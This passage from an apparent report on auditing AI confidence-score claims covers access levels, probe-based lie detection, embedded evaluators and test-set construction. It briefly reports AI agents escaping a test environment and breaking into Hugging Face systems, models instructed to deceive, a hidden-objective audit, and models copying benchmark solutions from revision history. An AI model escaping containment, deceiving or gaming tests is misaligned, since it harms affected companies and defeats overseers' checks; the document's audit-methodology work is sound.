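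An auditor who sees only the model's answers can't examine the score, but can send each question many times to estimate how often the model gets it right, and from that estimate the highest AUROC any pre-generation score could reach. If that ceiling is below 0.80 in the stated domain, the invented Norvale claim fails regardless of the scores. Repeating the same questions over several weeks may also reveal that the developer has changed the model without changing its release number.

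Once the auditor can see the score, they can measure discrimination and calibration with ordinary methods. Both concern how scores relate to outcomes, so deeper access adds little except protection against a service that treats the auditor differently from other customers. The auditor can also look for the observations that would refute earliness and internal origin. An AUROC clearly above the ceiling is a further sign that the score depends on the answer.

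These last two statements are harder to support. Suppose the invented score has an AUROC of 0.83 and the best question-only predictor has 0.77. The lead of 0.06 meets Norvale's promise of 0.05. That lead could come from a probe at the end of the prompt, or from a program that privately drafts five answers, counts how many agree, and stores the result for that prompt, and a customer couldn't tell which from their account.

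Token probabilities don't show whether the confidence was read before the model answered, because a service that drafts answers first can report them too. They are mainly useful for checking that the model is still the same one, since a change of model should show up in them sooner than in the answers. They also give the auditor an easy-to-compute score to compare with the developer's, based on how concentrated the probabilities are for the first token of the answer.

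If Norvale sends the auditor a file of activations and its probe, the auditor can recompute every score and compare it with the one the service displayed. A mismatch refutes the claim, but a match supports it only if the file is genuine, because Norvale could have read the activations after the answer or taken them from another model.

Extracting the activations removes most of that doubt. The auditor's script runs a question through the model, stops at the end of prefill, copies the activations at the agreed layer and position, and applies the developer's probe. The auditor then sends the same question to the public service from an ordinary account. If the probe's score matches the displayed score on every question, apart from rounding, the displayed score doesn't depend on the answer. Comparing answers or token probabilities from the two sources shows whether customers get the same model.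 The auditor can also train a new probe on the extracted activations to measure how much they improve on a predictor that uses only the question. Finding out when the live service computes its score takes other methods.

Access to the model's weights would give the auditor no additional data for this test, but it would let them work on their own machines, keep the test questions from the developer, and repeat the test months later. For a claim about confidence scores, these advantages probably don't justify asking for the asset that a developer guards most closely.

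Training records don't measure how well the score works, but they show which questions the developer used to fit the probe and the conversion to probabilities, how many layers and reading points it tried, and which release it used. If the code reads output tokens, the records can refute the claim that confidence is read before the model answers. They can also show that the probe's training set already contained many of the test questions, in which case a high AUROC on those questions means little.

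To test the hypothetical claim, an auditor could therefore reasonably request an ordinary account that displays the score, a session to extract activations on the developer's machines, and copies of the probe and its training records.

### Can more data replace access?

A developer that refuses such a session might offer more queries or more computing time instead. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) measures when such a trade would work.

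The method is for a researcher who already has full access and wants to know what an auditor with less would miss. The researcher chooses something to detect and trains a small neural network to act as the auditor. The network has fixed limits on access (how many of the model's layers it can read, counting inward from the output), data (the number of queries) and compute (the number of its own adjustable weights).

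Goyal and colleagues trained the network 64 times for each combination of the three, varying the random choices in the data and in the training. They then drew contour lines through the combinations that performed equally well. If a line slopes, the auditor can trade one resource for the other. If it runs parallel to the axis for access, more access doesn't help. The results are lower bounds on what is possible, because an auditor with a better method might do more with the same resources.

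Goyal and colleagues applied this to three tasks. In the fairness task, the network estimates the difference between a classifier's average predictions for two groups. They trained 1,650 small classifiers on artificial data and gave the network 4 to 100 queries per estimate. More queries reduced the average error by 0.04 to 0.10, provided the network had at least 10,000 weights. A larger network reduced it by 0.02 to 0.10, but access to internals reduced it by only 0.01 to 0.03. The fairness gap is a difference between two averages of outputs, so the outputs already contain the information the auditor needs.

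In the manipulation task, a developer receives a query but reports the model's response to a different input. The substitute input gives the opposite prediction, and the model is about equally sure of it. Using 1,500 small classifiers, Goyal and colleagues tested whether the network could tell honest responses from substituted ones on classifiers it had not seen. When the network had only the predictions, its AUROC stayed at about 0.50, however much data or compute it had.

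Access to the model's internals raised that figure. On average across the data and compute allowances, the number behind each prediction added 0.08, the hidden layer nearest the output added 0.06, and the one nearest the input added 0.05. The middle layer added almost nothing. These gains brought the average to about 0.69, which is well above guessing but too low to rule against a developer based on a single response. More data helped up to about 100 queries per classifier.

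The lie-detection task used four open language models with 24 to 72 billion weights. The transcripts came from Liars' Bench, a public collection of honest and dishonest replies. In the training transcripts, the model received an instruction either to answer truthfully or to deceive. A reply counted as a lie if the model had been instructed to deceive and gave a wrong answer to a question it otherwise answered correctly. The network received the question and the reply but not the text of the instruction.

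| Resources | Kind of lie tested | Average AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| 3,000 transcripts, no hidden layers | Same as in training | 0.90 |
| 100 transcripts, one hidden layer | Same as in training | 0.92 |
| 3,000 transcripts, full access | Same as in training | 0.99 |
| 3,000 transcripts, full access | New kinds | 0.67 |

Access to one hidden layer therefore helped slightly more than a thirtyfold increase in data. Nearly all the benefit came from the layer nearest the output, which added 0.13 on average, while each deeper layer added 0.01 or less. The network reached 0.91 on Gemma but only 0.78 on Mistral when it used the text of the reply alone. For Mistral, more data could make up for the lack of access to hidden layers.

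The new kinds of lie included denying knowledge to a user who had stated a harmful purpose, and choosing a different answer under the same kind of pressure. When Llama and Mistral chose different answers under pressure, the network did no better than guessing (0.49 and 0.47). When the network had access to hidden layers, training it on more transcripts made it slightly worse on average at detecting new lies. Goyal and colleagues suggest that the network had partly learned to recognise traces that the instruction to lie left in the activations.

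The contour maps show the best of the 64 runs, chosen by performance on the test set. This makes every combination look better than an auditor with one attempt should expect.

### What carries over to a confidence score

None of the three tasks tests a confidence score, so these figures are not estimates for Norvale, though some of the reasons behind them do apply.

An auditor can calculate discrimination, calibration and the fairness gap from scores and graded answers. An auditor with a limited budget should spend it on more questions and better grading before negotiating for access to the model's internals.

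Checking earliness and identity is closer to detecting manipulation. The auditor wants to know whether a reported number came from the stated computation, and the number itself is little evidence of that. Data cannot replace access here, because more questions narrow the uncertainty around AUROC but don't show when the service computed the score. An auditor who can run the model can recompute the score and compare it with the reported one. This is a stronger method than the one used by the network in the study, which had to judge responses from classifiers it could not run.

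The manipulation result matters more if the developer supplies the activations. The layer nearest the input helped in that task, plausibly because it still held information about the input that later layers had lost. An auditor could therefore ask for activations from an early layer as well as the one the probe reads, and use them to check that the activations belong to the right question. Nobody has shown that this works for a large language model, and the classifiers in the study had five inputs and three hidden layers.

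An auditor who wants to know whether a better probe exists should ask for activations from several layers. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues found that, for scores read before the answer, the best layer differed between sets of questions. Lie detection, the most closely related method that uses a model's internals, might suggest that one layer near the output is enough, but that would be risky to assume because the lie-detection network read activations averaged over the finished reply.

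The fall from 0.99 to 0.67 resembles the failure of trivia probes on school mathematics. An auditor with full access to the model can still get misleading results if the questions are too narrow. In the lie-detection study, some probes with more access did worse on new material than probes that used only token probabilities.

### The case for deeper access and the objections

Casper, Ezell and colleagues made the general case in *Black-Box Access Is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024). *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box* (2025) compared black-box evaluation to biology without a microscope and criticized it as mostly asking a machine whether it is safe.

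The evidence that deeper access helps is mixed. Goyal and colleagues cite an exercise by Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) in which a team with a model's weights and training data found its hidden objective, while a team limited to the public interface did not. They also cite Parrack, Attubato and Heimersheim (2026), who found that deception probes with access to internals only slightly outperformed black-box ones.

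Brundage and colleagues want auditors to have access to model internals, training processes, governance records and staff, in proportion to the audit's scope and the assurance it is meant to give. This favours a modest request here, because testing a claim about one score on short factual questions doesn't require access to a company's governance records.

Developers object that access could expose trade secrets, users' data and the model itself. Even the public interface carries some of these risks. Goyal and colleagues cite work in which researchers used such interfaces to infer a model's characteristics, extract training data and train imitations. Companies also worry that evaluators working in their offices could take proprietary information to rivals, according to a Reuters report relayed in CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*.

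These objections differ in strength for a confidence audit. Privacy is a minor problem, because the auditor brings the questions and doesn't need customers' conversations. It matters more if the auditor wants usage logs to learn what customers ask. The security objection is strongest against handing over weights, but the auditor doesn't need them. Trade secrets are harder to protect, because raw activations reveal the width of each layer, and a full set from every layer reveals how many layers there are.

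One compromise is for the auditor to work under supervision in the developer's offices, using the developer's equipment, and take away only agreed results. Brundage and colleagues suggest sharing the most sensitive information with only part of the audit team, on site and under a strict confidentiality agreement. They note that companies already share secrets under controlled terms with financial auditors, potential buyers and testers who try to break into their systems.

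Another option is a restricted interface that accepts a question and returns activations from one agreed position. It could also compress the activations, which would hide the size of the layer. Goyal and colleagues compressed each hidden state to 256 numbers in the lie-detection task and still reached 0.99. But the auditor may not be able to recompute the developer's score from compressed activations, so the interface would also have to return that score. The auditor would also have to trust that the interface reads the activations when and where the developer says it does.

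The developer could instead run the auditor's code on its own machines, after checking that the code doesn't copy anything it shouldn't. How much this proves depends on who controls the run. If the auditor sends a script and gets a file back, the result is no stronger as evidence than activations the developer computed. If the auditor is in the room, can inspect the software and reveals the questions only when the run begins, the result is almost as strong as if the auditor had extracted the activations itself. Cryptographic methods can replace some of this supervision by tying a score to a particular model or time.

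### What outsiders have been allowed to see

Open models have long allowed every kind of access to the model itself. In July 2025, the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Supporting External Safety Research* listed DeepSeek, Meta and Zhipu AI as developers that published the weights of their most advanced models. Google DeepMind and xAI published weights only for less advanced models. Anthropic had given one outside researcher, Ryan Greenblatt of the nonprofit Redwood Research, access similar to an employee's.

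Outside testers of closed models often had little time before release. miclchen's *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models* lists examples from less than a week for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to two weeks for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. An auditor who arrived with questions and software ready could do a useful confidence audit in that time, since a simple probe takes only minutes to train.

A serious incident led to deeper but still limited access. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents (models that carry out tasks by themselves) escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Three researchers, two from the nonprofit evaluator METR and one from Redwood, investigated and published their findings in August. They first had two days on site and later returned twice, for six days in total, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment"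 doesn't look independent at all* (2026). They had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgment they described as significantly worse than human researchers'.

Goyal and colleagues add that the investigators had to keep to seven agreed questions and could not query the main model involved. OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the investigators' report. Under the same terms, an auditor of the invented Norvale claim could not run any test questions through the model, so even discrimination would remain untested.

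A separate exercise that summer is a better precedent for supervised extraction. From 21 July to 11 August, METR and Redwood each sent one researcher to test OpenAI's system for monitoring its agents. CNA reports that they had access to internal code, documentation and some technical staff. OpenAI staff accompanied them on site, and the devices they used never left the building. The researchers found several new weaknesses. OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got a broad summary from which OpenAI could remove sensitive details. The researchers could not independently disclose what it had removed.

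In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies. Anthropic pledged to host such evaluators and give them access comparable to an employee's, and Sam Altman of OpenAI also promised "employee-like access." Anthropic named the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* notes that Anthropic pays Accenture directly and that the two already had a joint business group. In an open letter, a group of evaluators argued that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess.

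Anthropic later gave six METR researchers company laptops, office space and internal tools similar to those of its own risk-assessment teams, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, which cites TechCrunch. METR can publish without Anthropic's approval, but Anthropic may ask it to remove customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture. METR may say publicly whether it considers a removal justified. An auditor on these terms could probably publish AUROC and calibration figures in full but might have to leave out which layer the probe reads.

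On 16 November 2026, OpenAI announced pilots with METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi quotes the terms at length and judges that they fall well short of Altman's pledge. Goodfire's researchers will analyse model internals, so they come closest to the access that a confidence audit needs. But their findings are mainly for OpenAI's own staff, and thezvi remarks that the arrangement looks a lot like contract work. The other three will study misaligned behaviour, monitoring and safety evaluations. None of the announced assessments covers whether a confidence score is accurate.

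Apollo's terms are the most detailed. A team of six will work inside OpenAI for four months, with access to agreed models, periods and questions. Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos para detectar si sus modelos de IA intentan* (2026) reports that OpenAI may withhold information for security reasons, to protect intellectual property or because of technical difficulties, but has agreed not to withhold it merely because it is unfavourable. Apollo may not publish what OpenAI employees say in conversation unless Apollo can establish it independently or OpenAI formally confirms it. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes Apollo's right to explain these conditions and limits publicly as essential to the pilot.

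Critics focused on contact with staff. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, complained in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that no assessor can read OpenAI's internal messages and that only two of the four assessors seem free to talk to employees. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that assessors can ask to speak to people who are not on the approved list. These limits matter less for a confidence audit, which consists mostly of running questions and comparing numbers, but they would matter if the training records were incomplete and only the engineers who built the probe could explain them.

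### Access by law and by contract

All these arrangements are voluntary. So is the White House accord of September 2026, in which Anthropic, OpenAI and other large developers committed to using independent external auditors. Some laws do require audits or related assessments. Goyal and colleagues list New York City's law on automated hiring tools, a California law on companion chatbots and the EU's Digital Services Act. The FRONTIER Act, a bill introduced in the US Congress in July 2026, would add audit requirements for developers of the most advanced models. California's SB 53 already requires such developers to report critical safety incidents, but its definition of such incidents is so narrow that the Hugging Face breach did not qualify.

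A duty to undergo an audit doesn't determine what the auditor may see. Goyal and colleagues do not say whether any of these laws entitles an auditor to a model's activations. A private auditor should not count on such a right without legal advice, so it is safer to secure access by contract. For the invented Norvale audit, the contract should name the layers and token positions to read, who runs the extraction code, and which records of the probe's training the auditor will receive. It should also include two of the terms that Apollo obtained, which bar the developer from withholding evidence merely because it is unfavourable and allow the auditor to say publicly what it could not check.

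## Building the reference test set

An auditor who can run the model and read its scores still needs a reference test set, which is a collection of questions with verified answers for checking the claim. The auditor defines the population of questions that the claim covers, draws a sample, verifies the answers, seals the set, and runs the model on it once. The order matters because an auditor who can change the questions after seeing the scores can reach almost any verdict.

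### Which questions the claim covers

The claim by Norvale, an invented developer, covers "short factual questions in English". The auditor turns this into a written rule for which questions belong, for example those with at most 40 words and a single answer that a published source confirms. The auditor also needs to know how common each kind of question is, because accuracy and calibration depend on the mix. Only Norvale's usage logs record what customers ask. If Norvale won't share even a breakdown by topic, the auditor has to assume a mix and state it with the results.

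The auditor then divides the population into strata, which are groups to sample and report separately. Useful ways to group the questions are by topic, type of answer (a date, a name, a number), length, and how well known the subject is. A claim about several languages needs a stratum for each. Norvale's claim covers only English, but that still includes misspelled questions and questions about foreign subjects.

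Ready-made sets rarely have the right mix of questions. In *SimpleQA Verified*, Haas, Yona and colleagues (2025) examined SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 hard factual questions that OpenAI released in 2024. They found that 32.8% ask for a date and 24.1% for a person's name, and that 119 ask when Colombian municipalities were founded. Their cleaned version has 1,000 questions with a more even spread of topics and answer types. An auditor who used this version would still have to reweight the results to match customers' questions, which aren't evenly spread.

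Customers also ask questions that have no answer. Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *AbstentionBench*, combined 20 datasets to test whether models decline such questions. *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* (2026) sorts the questions into six types: those that leave out necessary context, have an answer that nobody knows, rest on a false premise, ask for an opinion, have several readings, or have an answer that has changed since the model's training. Each dataset also contains answerable questions, so a model can't do well by refusing everything. *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (2026) pairs the two kinds more closely, matching underspecified school mathematics problems with the answerable originals. An auditor should pair questions in the same way, since a probe could otherwise detect unanswerable questions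 by their style.

These questions need their own grading rule. Suppose the question is who won a battle that never took place. If "there was no such battle" counts as correct, the confidence score should be high whenever the model will notice that the battle is made up. If every refusal to name a winner counts as wrong, the score should be low. A probe trained only on answerable questions has probably learned neither rule, so the auditor should report results on these questions separately from the main figures. People should do at least some of the grading. In *XYBench* (2026), which tests replies to questions based on misconceptions, agreement between GPT-4.1 and human graders ranged from 0.44 to 0.87, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

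It is also worth including a small batch of questions from domains the developer did not name. Results on school mathematics, for example, are likely to be bad, because probes trained on trivia transfer poorly to it. That wouldn't refute Norvale's claim, but if the product also displays a score beside mathematics answers, its users need to know that the score means little there.

### Getting enough right and wrong answers

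The precision of an AUROC estimate depends mostly on the number of right answers or wrong answers, whichever is smaller. If a model answers 98% of 1,000 questions correctly, there are only 20 wrong answers. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues therefore chose datasets on which their models had moderate accuracy. They also avoided multiple-choice questions, which a model can get right by guessing.

Wrong answers are even scarcer when a model often declines to answer. *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a page of test results from Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, gives Google's Gemini 4 Argon a hallucination rate of 4%. This rate is the share of wrong answers among replies that were not fully correct. If a model with that rate answered half of 1,000 questions correctly, only 20 replies would be wrong, and the other 480 would be refusals or partly correct. An audit that left out refusals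 would have very few wrong answers to study.

Choosing harder questions produces more wrong answers, but it also changes the figures. Suppose 80% of customers' questions are about well-known subjects, on which the invented model is right 95% of the time, and 20% are about obscure ones, on which it is right 60% of the time. The score is 0.95 for every well-known subject and 0.70 for every obscure one. If the auditor draws 1,000 questions from each group, they would expect 450 wrong answers, compared with 240 from a plain random sample of 2,000.

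To undo the distortion, the auditor weights each question by its stratum's share of the population divided by that stratum's share of the sample. Here the weight is 0.8 / 0.5 = 1.6 for questions about well-known subjects and 0.2 / 0.5 = 0.4 for questions about obscure ones. For AUROC, the auditor weights each pair of one right and one wrong answer by the product of their questions' weights.

| Measure | Unweighted | Weighted |
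|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 77.5% | 88.0% |
| Calibration error | 0.05 | 0.02 |
| AUROC | 0.751 | 0.765 |

Without the weights, the score is right at Norvale's limit for calibration error. With them, it passes comfortably.

Choosing questions by whether the audited model got them right distorts calibration far more. Suppose the model correctly answers 80 of 100 questions scored 0.8. If the auditor keeps all 20 wrong answers and a random quarter of the right ones, only 50% of the remaining answers are right, and a perfectly calibrated score seems to be off by 0.30. Counting each remaining right answer four times restores the 80%. AUROC doesn't change on average, because the auditor dropped right answers at random.

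Weighting cannot correct for the absence of questions that had no chance of selection. Haas and colleagues discarded questions that three leading models all answered correctly, and *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025) describes a set of factual questions chosen because they were hard for open models. On sets like these, a score that is well calibrated for customers' questions can look overconfident, and the auditor can't calculate by how much.

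### Averages that hide a failing stratum

In the example above, the weighted calibration error of 0.02 passes, although the score overstates accuracy on obscure subjects by 0.10. Pooling subjects can even hide such errors completely. Suppose half the questions scored 0.80 are about science, where the model is right 90% of the time, and half are about sport, where it is right 70% of the time. Overall the model is right 80% of the time, so the calibration error is zero, even though the score is off by 0.10 in each subject.

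Pooling strata can also raise AUROC above its value in any single stratum, as it did when David mixed easy and hard mathematics problems. The auditor should therefore calculate both measures for every stratum and agree with the developer beforehand which strata have to pass. Each of those strata needs enough questions.

### Keeping the questions separate from development

A test question can leak into the model's training data, the probe's training data, or the data used to calibrate the score.

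A test question has leaked if the training data contains it together with its answer. It isn't leakage if the training data contains only the fact that the question asks about, because customers rely on the model having learned from a great deal of text. Suppose a score has an AUROC of 0.75 on new questions, of which the model answers 60% correctly. If 30% of the test questions come from the training data, and the model answers all of these correctly and they receive the highest scores, AUROC rises to 0.85. The invented Norvale claim would then pass because of memorised questions.

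An auditor can detect whether test questions leaked into the training data by writing new questions about old facts, with the same mix of topics and difficulty, and comparing the results with those on published questions. The auditor can also reword the published questions. If a model answers the published wording correctly but fails on new wordings, it has probably memorised the question. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) tests each fact with ten questions, some of which ask for it in reverse. Questions about events after the end of training can't have leaked, but the model will get nearly all of them wrong, so they mainly test whether the confidence score drops when it should.

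The evidence on how much public sets have leaked is mixed. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* (2026) cited training leakage and flawed tests as the reasons for dropping that public set of programming tasks, and recommended a newer set, SWE-bench Pro. OpenAI later withdrew that recommendation too, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*. The best result on SWE-bench Pro had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, and some models had copied solutions from the projects' revision history.

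Artificial Analysis found no such problem for factual questions in October 2026. Across 86 models, results on its published and unpublished questions had a correlation of 0.991 and differed by 0.2 points on average, on a scale from −100 to 100. This is weak evidence about any one developer, because the average could hide a few models that had trained on the published questions.

Leakage of test questions into the probe's training data can inflate the score more. A linear probe that reads 4,000 activations can perfectly separate right answers from wrong ones on almost any 4,000 training questions, even if the marks are random. Near-duplicates of test questions also inflate the score, though less. A probe trained on a hundred questions about the founding of Colombian municipalities will do well on the next one just because it has learned that the model gets them wrong.

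The auditor should compare the test set with the probe's training records and remove both exact and close matches. Haas and colleagues removed such matches within SimpleQA by keeping only one question per source document, then comparing questions by meaning and by shared words, and checking the doubtful cases by hand. These steps cut the set from 4,326 questions to 2,664. If the developer provides no records, newly written questions are the safest choice.

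Calibration will look good on any test questions that leaked into the calibration data. If the developer converts scores to probabilities by looking up how often the model was right in each score group, the calibration error on those same questions is zero, but it could be large on new ones. The auditor should again use a fresh set of questions, and should also ask how accurate the model was on the calibration questions, to see whether they were too easy.

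### Public, private and developer-supplied sets

Anyone can inspect the answers in a public set and repeat the test, but the developer may have used the set to train the model or the probe. A private set avoids this, but outsiders have to trust the auditor's answers until the auditor publishes them. A set from the developer may match customers' questions best, but the developer can leave out the strata where the score fails. The verdict should therefore rest on a private set, with a public one as a cross-check. The developer's set is useful for reproducing the developer's figures, and its breakdown by topic can guide the sampling.

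*PredictaBoard* (Pacchiardi, Voudouris and colleagues, 2025) is the closest existing template for such a test. It collects the results of 41 language models on each of 11,383 questions from MMLU-Pro, a public multiple-choice set, and of 38 of those models on each of 5,761 questions from BIG-Bench Hard. Researchers can submit predictors of where each model succeeds. A predictor may use the model's activations on the question but not its output, which is almost exactly the condition on a pre-generation score. Fixed random splits of MMLU-Pro separate the training, selection and test questions, and BIG-Bench Hard is used to test the predictors on unfamiliar material.

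Pacchiardi and colleagues judged each pair of a model and a predictor partly by the share of questions a user could accept while keeping the model's accuracy on them above 80%, 90% or 95%. That share fell sharply when the threshold rose from 80% to 90%, and the best pairs differed between thresholds. Their own predictors all saw only the question. Most ranked questions little better than chance, and a few reached an AUROC near 0.7.

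On TriviaQA, similar predictors reached between 0.76 and 0.85 for the six models that Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues tested. The comparison is loose because the models differ, but it suggests that a developer who picks the test set can also pick how strong the question-only rival looks.

Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) used an automated system to generate the 6,000 questions in *AA-Omniscience* from authoritative sources. The system also made vague questions more specific. For example, it changed "Which case addressed remoteness of damage in contract law?" to ask about a Privy Council case from 2020. The researchers told the models to answer only if confident. An auditor who reuses the questions should drop that instruction unless the product also uses it, because it changes how often the model declines.

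| Set | Contents | State in late 2026 | Use in a confidence audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | General trivia | Public; too easy for leading models since at least 2025 | Checking figures for small open models |
| SimpleQA Verified | 1,000 hard factual questions | Public since September 2025; nearly trivial for a model with web search | Public cross-check with search off |
| FACTS Parametric | 2,104 hard factual questions with answers in Wikipedia | Half public, half private | Comparing public and private results |
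| AA-Omniscience v1.1 | Expert questions on 42 topics | Part public; easiest questions removed in October 2026; top accuracy 68% | Strong models, which still make mistakes on it |
| AbstentionBench | 20 datasets of answerable and unanswerable questions | In use in October 2026 studies | Stratum of questions without answers |
| PredictaBoard | Results of 41 models on public sets | Newest models in its first release are versions of GPT-4o | Pattern for splitting the data |

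None of these sets samples from what customers ask, so none can carry the verdict on the invented Norvale claim alone.

### Verifying the answers

Published answer keys contain mistakes. One question in MMLU, an older public set of multiple-choice questions on academic subjects, asks for a biotic (living) factor that could affect a population's growth. *Auditing MCQA Benchmarks through Probability Landscapes* (2026) points out that the key marks the destruction of the ozone layer as correct, when the right choice is a sudden reduction in animal food.

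Comparing models' answers with the key finds some of these mistakes. EconoTimes' *Preprint Finds 63 Incorrect MMLU Answer Keys Among 69 Disputed Questions* (2026) reports a study by Liang Yue and Eric Vance, who gave 5,406 MMLU questions to twelve models. On 69 questions, all twelve chose the same answer, which differed from the key's. The researchers could resolve 63 of these cases, and the key was wrong in all of them. But this method would have missed 51 of 85 errors that an earlier expert review had found, so the auditor also has to check a random sample of the questions on which no model's answer differs from the key.

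Choosing only hard questions raises the share with wrong answer keys. Suppose that 2% of keys are wrong, that a wrong key makes every answer look wrong, and that a model knows 90% of the answers. Keeping only the questions it seems to miss raises the share of wrong keys to 17%. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* reports a similar figure. It reviewed 237 facts for which four leading models all failed at least one question, and discarded 43 of them, or 18%. It found three errors in 50 further facts on which three of the four models were wrong.

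Faulty answer keys harm a calibration test more than a ranking of models. In *From Small to Large* (2026), Claude Opus 5.5 reviewed the keys of 612 medical questions, and a second review upheld 125 of its objections. Removing those questions raised the accuracy of all twelve tested models by two to three percentage points and left their order almost unchanged. For Norvale, a shift that large could use up half the tolerance for calibration error.

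Answer keys also go out of date. *Officially corrected errors persist in AI training data* (2026) asked five models 59 questions whose answers had changed because of official corrections, mostly to legal and technical texts. Of the 127 answers that committed to one version, 57 gave the uncorrected one. A key copied from the uncorrected text would mark all 57 as right, so each key needs a dated source that the auditor has checked for corrections.

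### What a 5% grading error does

Even with a perfect key, the grader can misjudge an answer. If p is the share of answers in a score group that are truly right, and e is the chance that grading turns a right answer into a wrong one or the reverse, the share that appears right is:

> p(1 − e) + (1 − p)e

For p = 0.95 and e = 0.05, this is 0.9025 + 0.0025 = 0.905. A perfectly calibrated score of 0.95 then seems to be off by 0.045, which leaves 0.005 of Norvale's tolerance of 0.05. The two kinds of mistake cancel out at p = 0.5, and the distortion is largest when the score is very high or very low.

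Grading errors also pull AUROC towards 0.5. Suppose that right and wrong answers are equally common and the true AUROC is 0.85. Take a random answer marked right and a random answer marked wrong:

- Both marks are correct with probability 0.95 × 0.95 = 0.9025, and the score ranks the pair properly 85% of the time.
- One mark is wrong with probability 2 × 0.95 × 0.05 = 0.095. Both answers are then truly right or both truly wrong, so the ranking is a coin toss.
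- Both marks are wrong with probability 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.0025, and the ranking looks proper only 15% of the time.

The apparent AUROC is 0.9025 × 0.85 + 0.095 × 0.5 + 0.0025 × 0.15 = 0.815. Norvale's score would need a true AUROC of 0.833 to show 0.80, and a true lead of 0.05 over a question-only predictor would appear as 0.045 and fail. If the model is right 90% of the time, the same grading error lowers the apparent AUROC much more, because nearly a third of the answers marked wrong are actually right. A true AUROC of 0.85 then appears as about 0.735.

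These calculations assume that mistakes are unrelated to the score. Faulty answer keys break that assumption because some contradict correct answers that the model gives reliably and with high scores.

Better instructions to the grader remove some errors. Haas and colleagues had a model grade each reply ten times, then read the replies whose grades varied most. The grades usually varied because the reply included extra information, gave an approximate number, or partly refused to answer. Haas and colleagues therefore added an acceptable range to each numerical answer. For a count of 8,282 volunteers, any number from 8,199 to 8,365 now counts as correct.

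Double grading reduces grading errors further. If two graders each make independent mistakes 5% of the time, they disagree on 9.5% of answers, and a careful third person grades those. They make the same mistake on 0.25%. If the third person is always right, the group that is truly 95% right appears 94.8% right, and the AUROC of 0.85 appears as 0.848.

Two language models are not independent graders, however. In *Reliability, validity, and diagnostic evidence for multi-model LLM short-answer scoring* (2026), three models graded about 1,000 short answers and made between 154 and 169 mistakes each. All three misgraded the same 89 answers. If their mistakes had been independent, they would have shared about four. At least one of the two graders should therefore be a person. Double grading also can't catch errors in the answer key, because both graders rely on it.

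To correct for the remaining grading errors, the auditor can have people recheck a random sample of graded answers from every score group, without seeing the scores, and estimate how often the grader was wrong. If the grader wrongly accepts and wrongly rejects answers at the same rate e, the true share is (observed − e) / (1 − 2e). With an observed share of 0.905 and an error rate of 0.05, this gives (0.905 − 0.05) / 0.90 = 0.95. The two rates usually need separate estimates because they can differ. One of the three models in the short-answer study, for example, wrongly accepted 44 answers and wrongly rejected 125.

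### Sealing the set and running it once

Before the run, the auditor makes a cryptographic commitment to the questions, answers, strata and weights. To do this, the auditor adds a long random string to the file containing them and computes a hash, a short code that changes if anything in the file changes. The developer receives only the hash. It can't recover the questions from this, but can later confirm that the auditor didn't swap any of them after seeing the scores. The developer also has to fix the model release, the probe and the conversion to probabilities before it sees any questions.

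The agreed settings matter as much as the questions. Epoch AI, a research organisation, found that one model's accuracy on a set of science questions varied between 74% and 80% depending on the configuration, according to The Decoder's *AI benchmarks are broken and the industry keeps using them anyway*. Another model scored around 80% through some providers and less than 40% through others, partly because of empty or cut-off replies. The auditor should decide in advance which technical faults justify sending a question again, and log each fault. Otherwise the auditor could count a broken connection as a wrong answer, or resend a question that the model simply got wrong.

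If the claim concerns a success rate, one run can include several answers to each question. But once the questions have passed through the developer's service, the developer can store them and may train a later version of the model or probe on them. Any trial run should therefore use different questions. An auditor who expects a dispute or a new release can write twice as many questions at the start, split them at random into two sealed halves, and send only one.

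## Measuring the score and setting error tolerances

After the run, the auditor has a score and a mark for every answer. Four standard measures summarise them, but each can look good even when the scores would mislead users.

### Four measures on ten answers

Suppose the invented model Norvale-2 answers ten questions and displays only three different scores.

| Score | Answers | Right | Accuracy | Gap between score and accuracy |
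|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 5 | 4 | 0.80 | 0.10 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 1 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 0.2 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0.20 |

To calculate AUROC, the auditor pairs every right answer with every wrong one:

> AUROC = (pairs in which the right answer scores higher + half of the tied pairs) / all pairs

Pairing each of five right answers with each of five wrong ones gives 25 pairs. The right answer scores higher in 19 of them and ties in 5, so AUROC is (19 + 2.5) / 25 = 0.86.

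The two calibration measures use the gaps. Write n for the number of answers and n_k for the number in group k:

> ECE = Σ (n_k / n) × |accuracy_k − average score_k|
>
> Largest group error = the largest of the gaps |accuracy_k − average score_k|

Here ECE is 0.5 × 0.10 + 0.2 × 0 + 0.3 × 0.20 = 0.11, and the largest group error is 0.20.

The Brier score needs no groups. It compares each score s_i with its outcome y_i, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

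> Brier score = (1 / n) × Σ (s_i − y_i)²

The four right answers with a score of 0.9 contribute 0.01 each, and the wrong one contributes 0.81. With the other five answers included, the average is 0.147, where lower is better.

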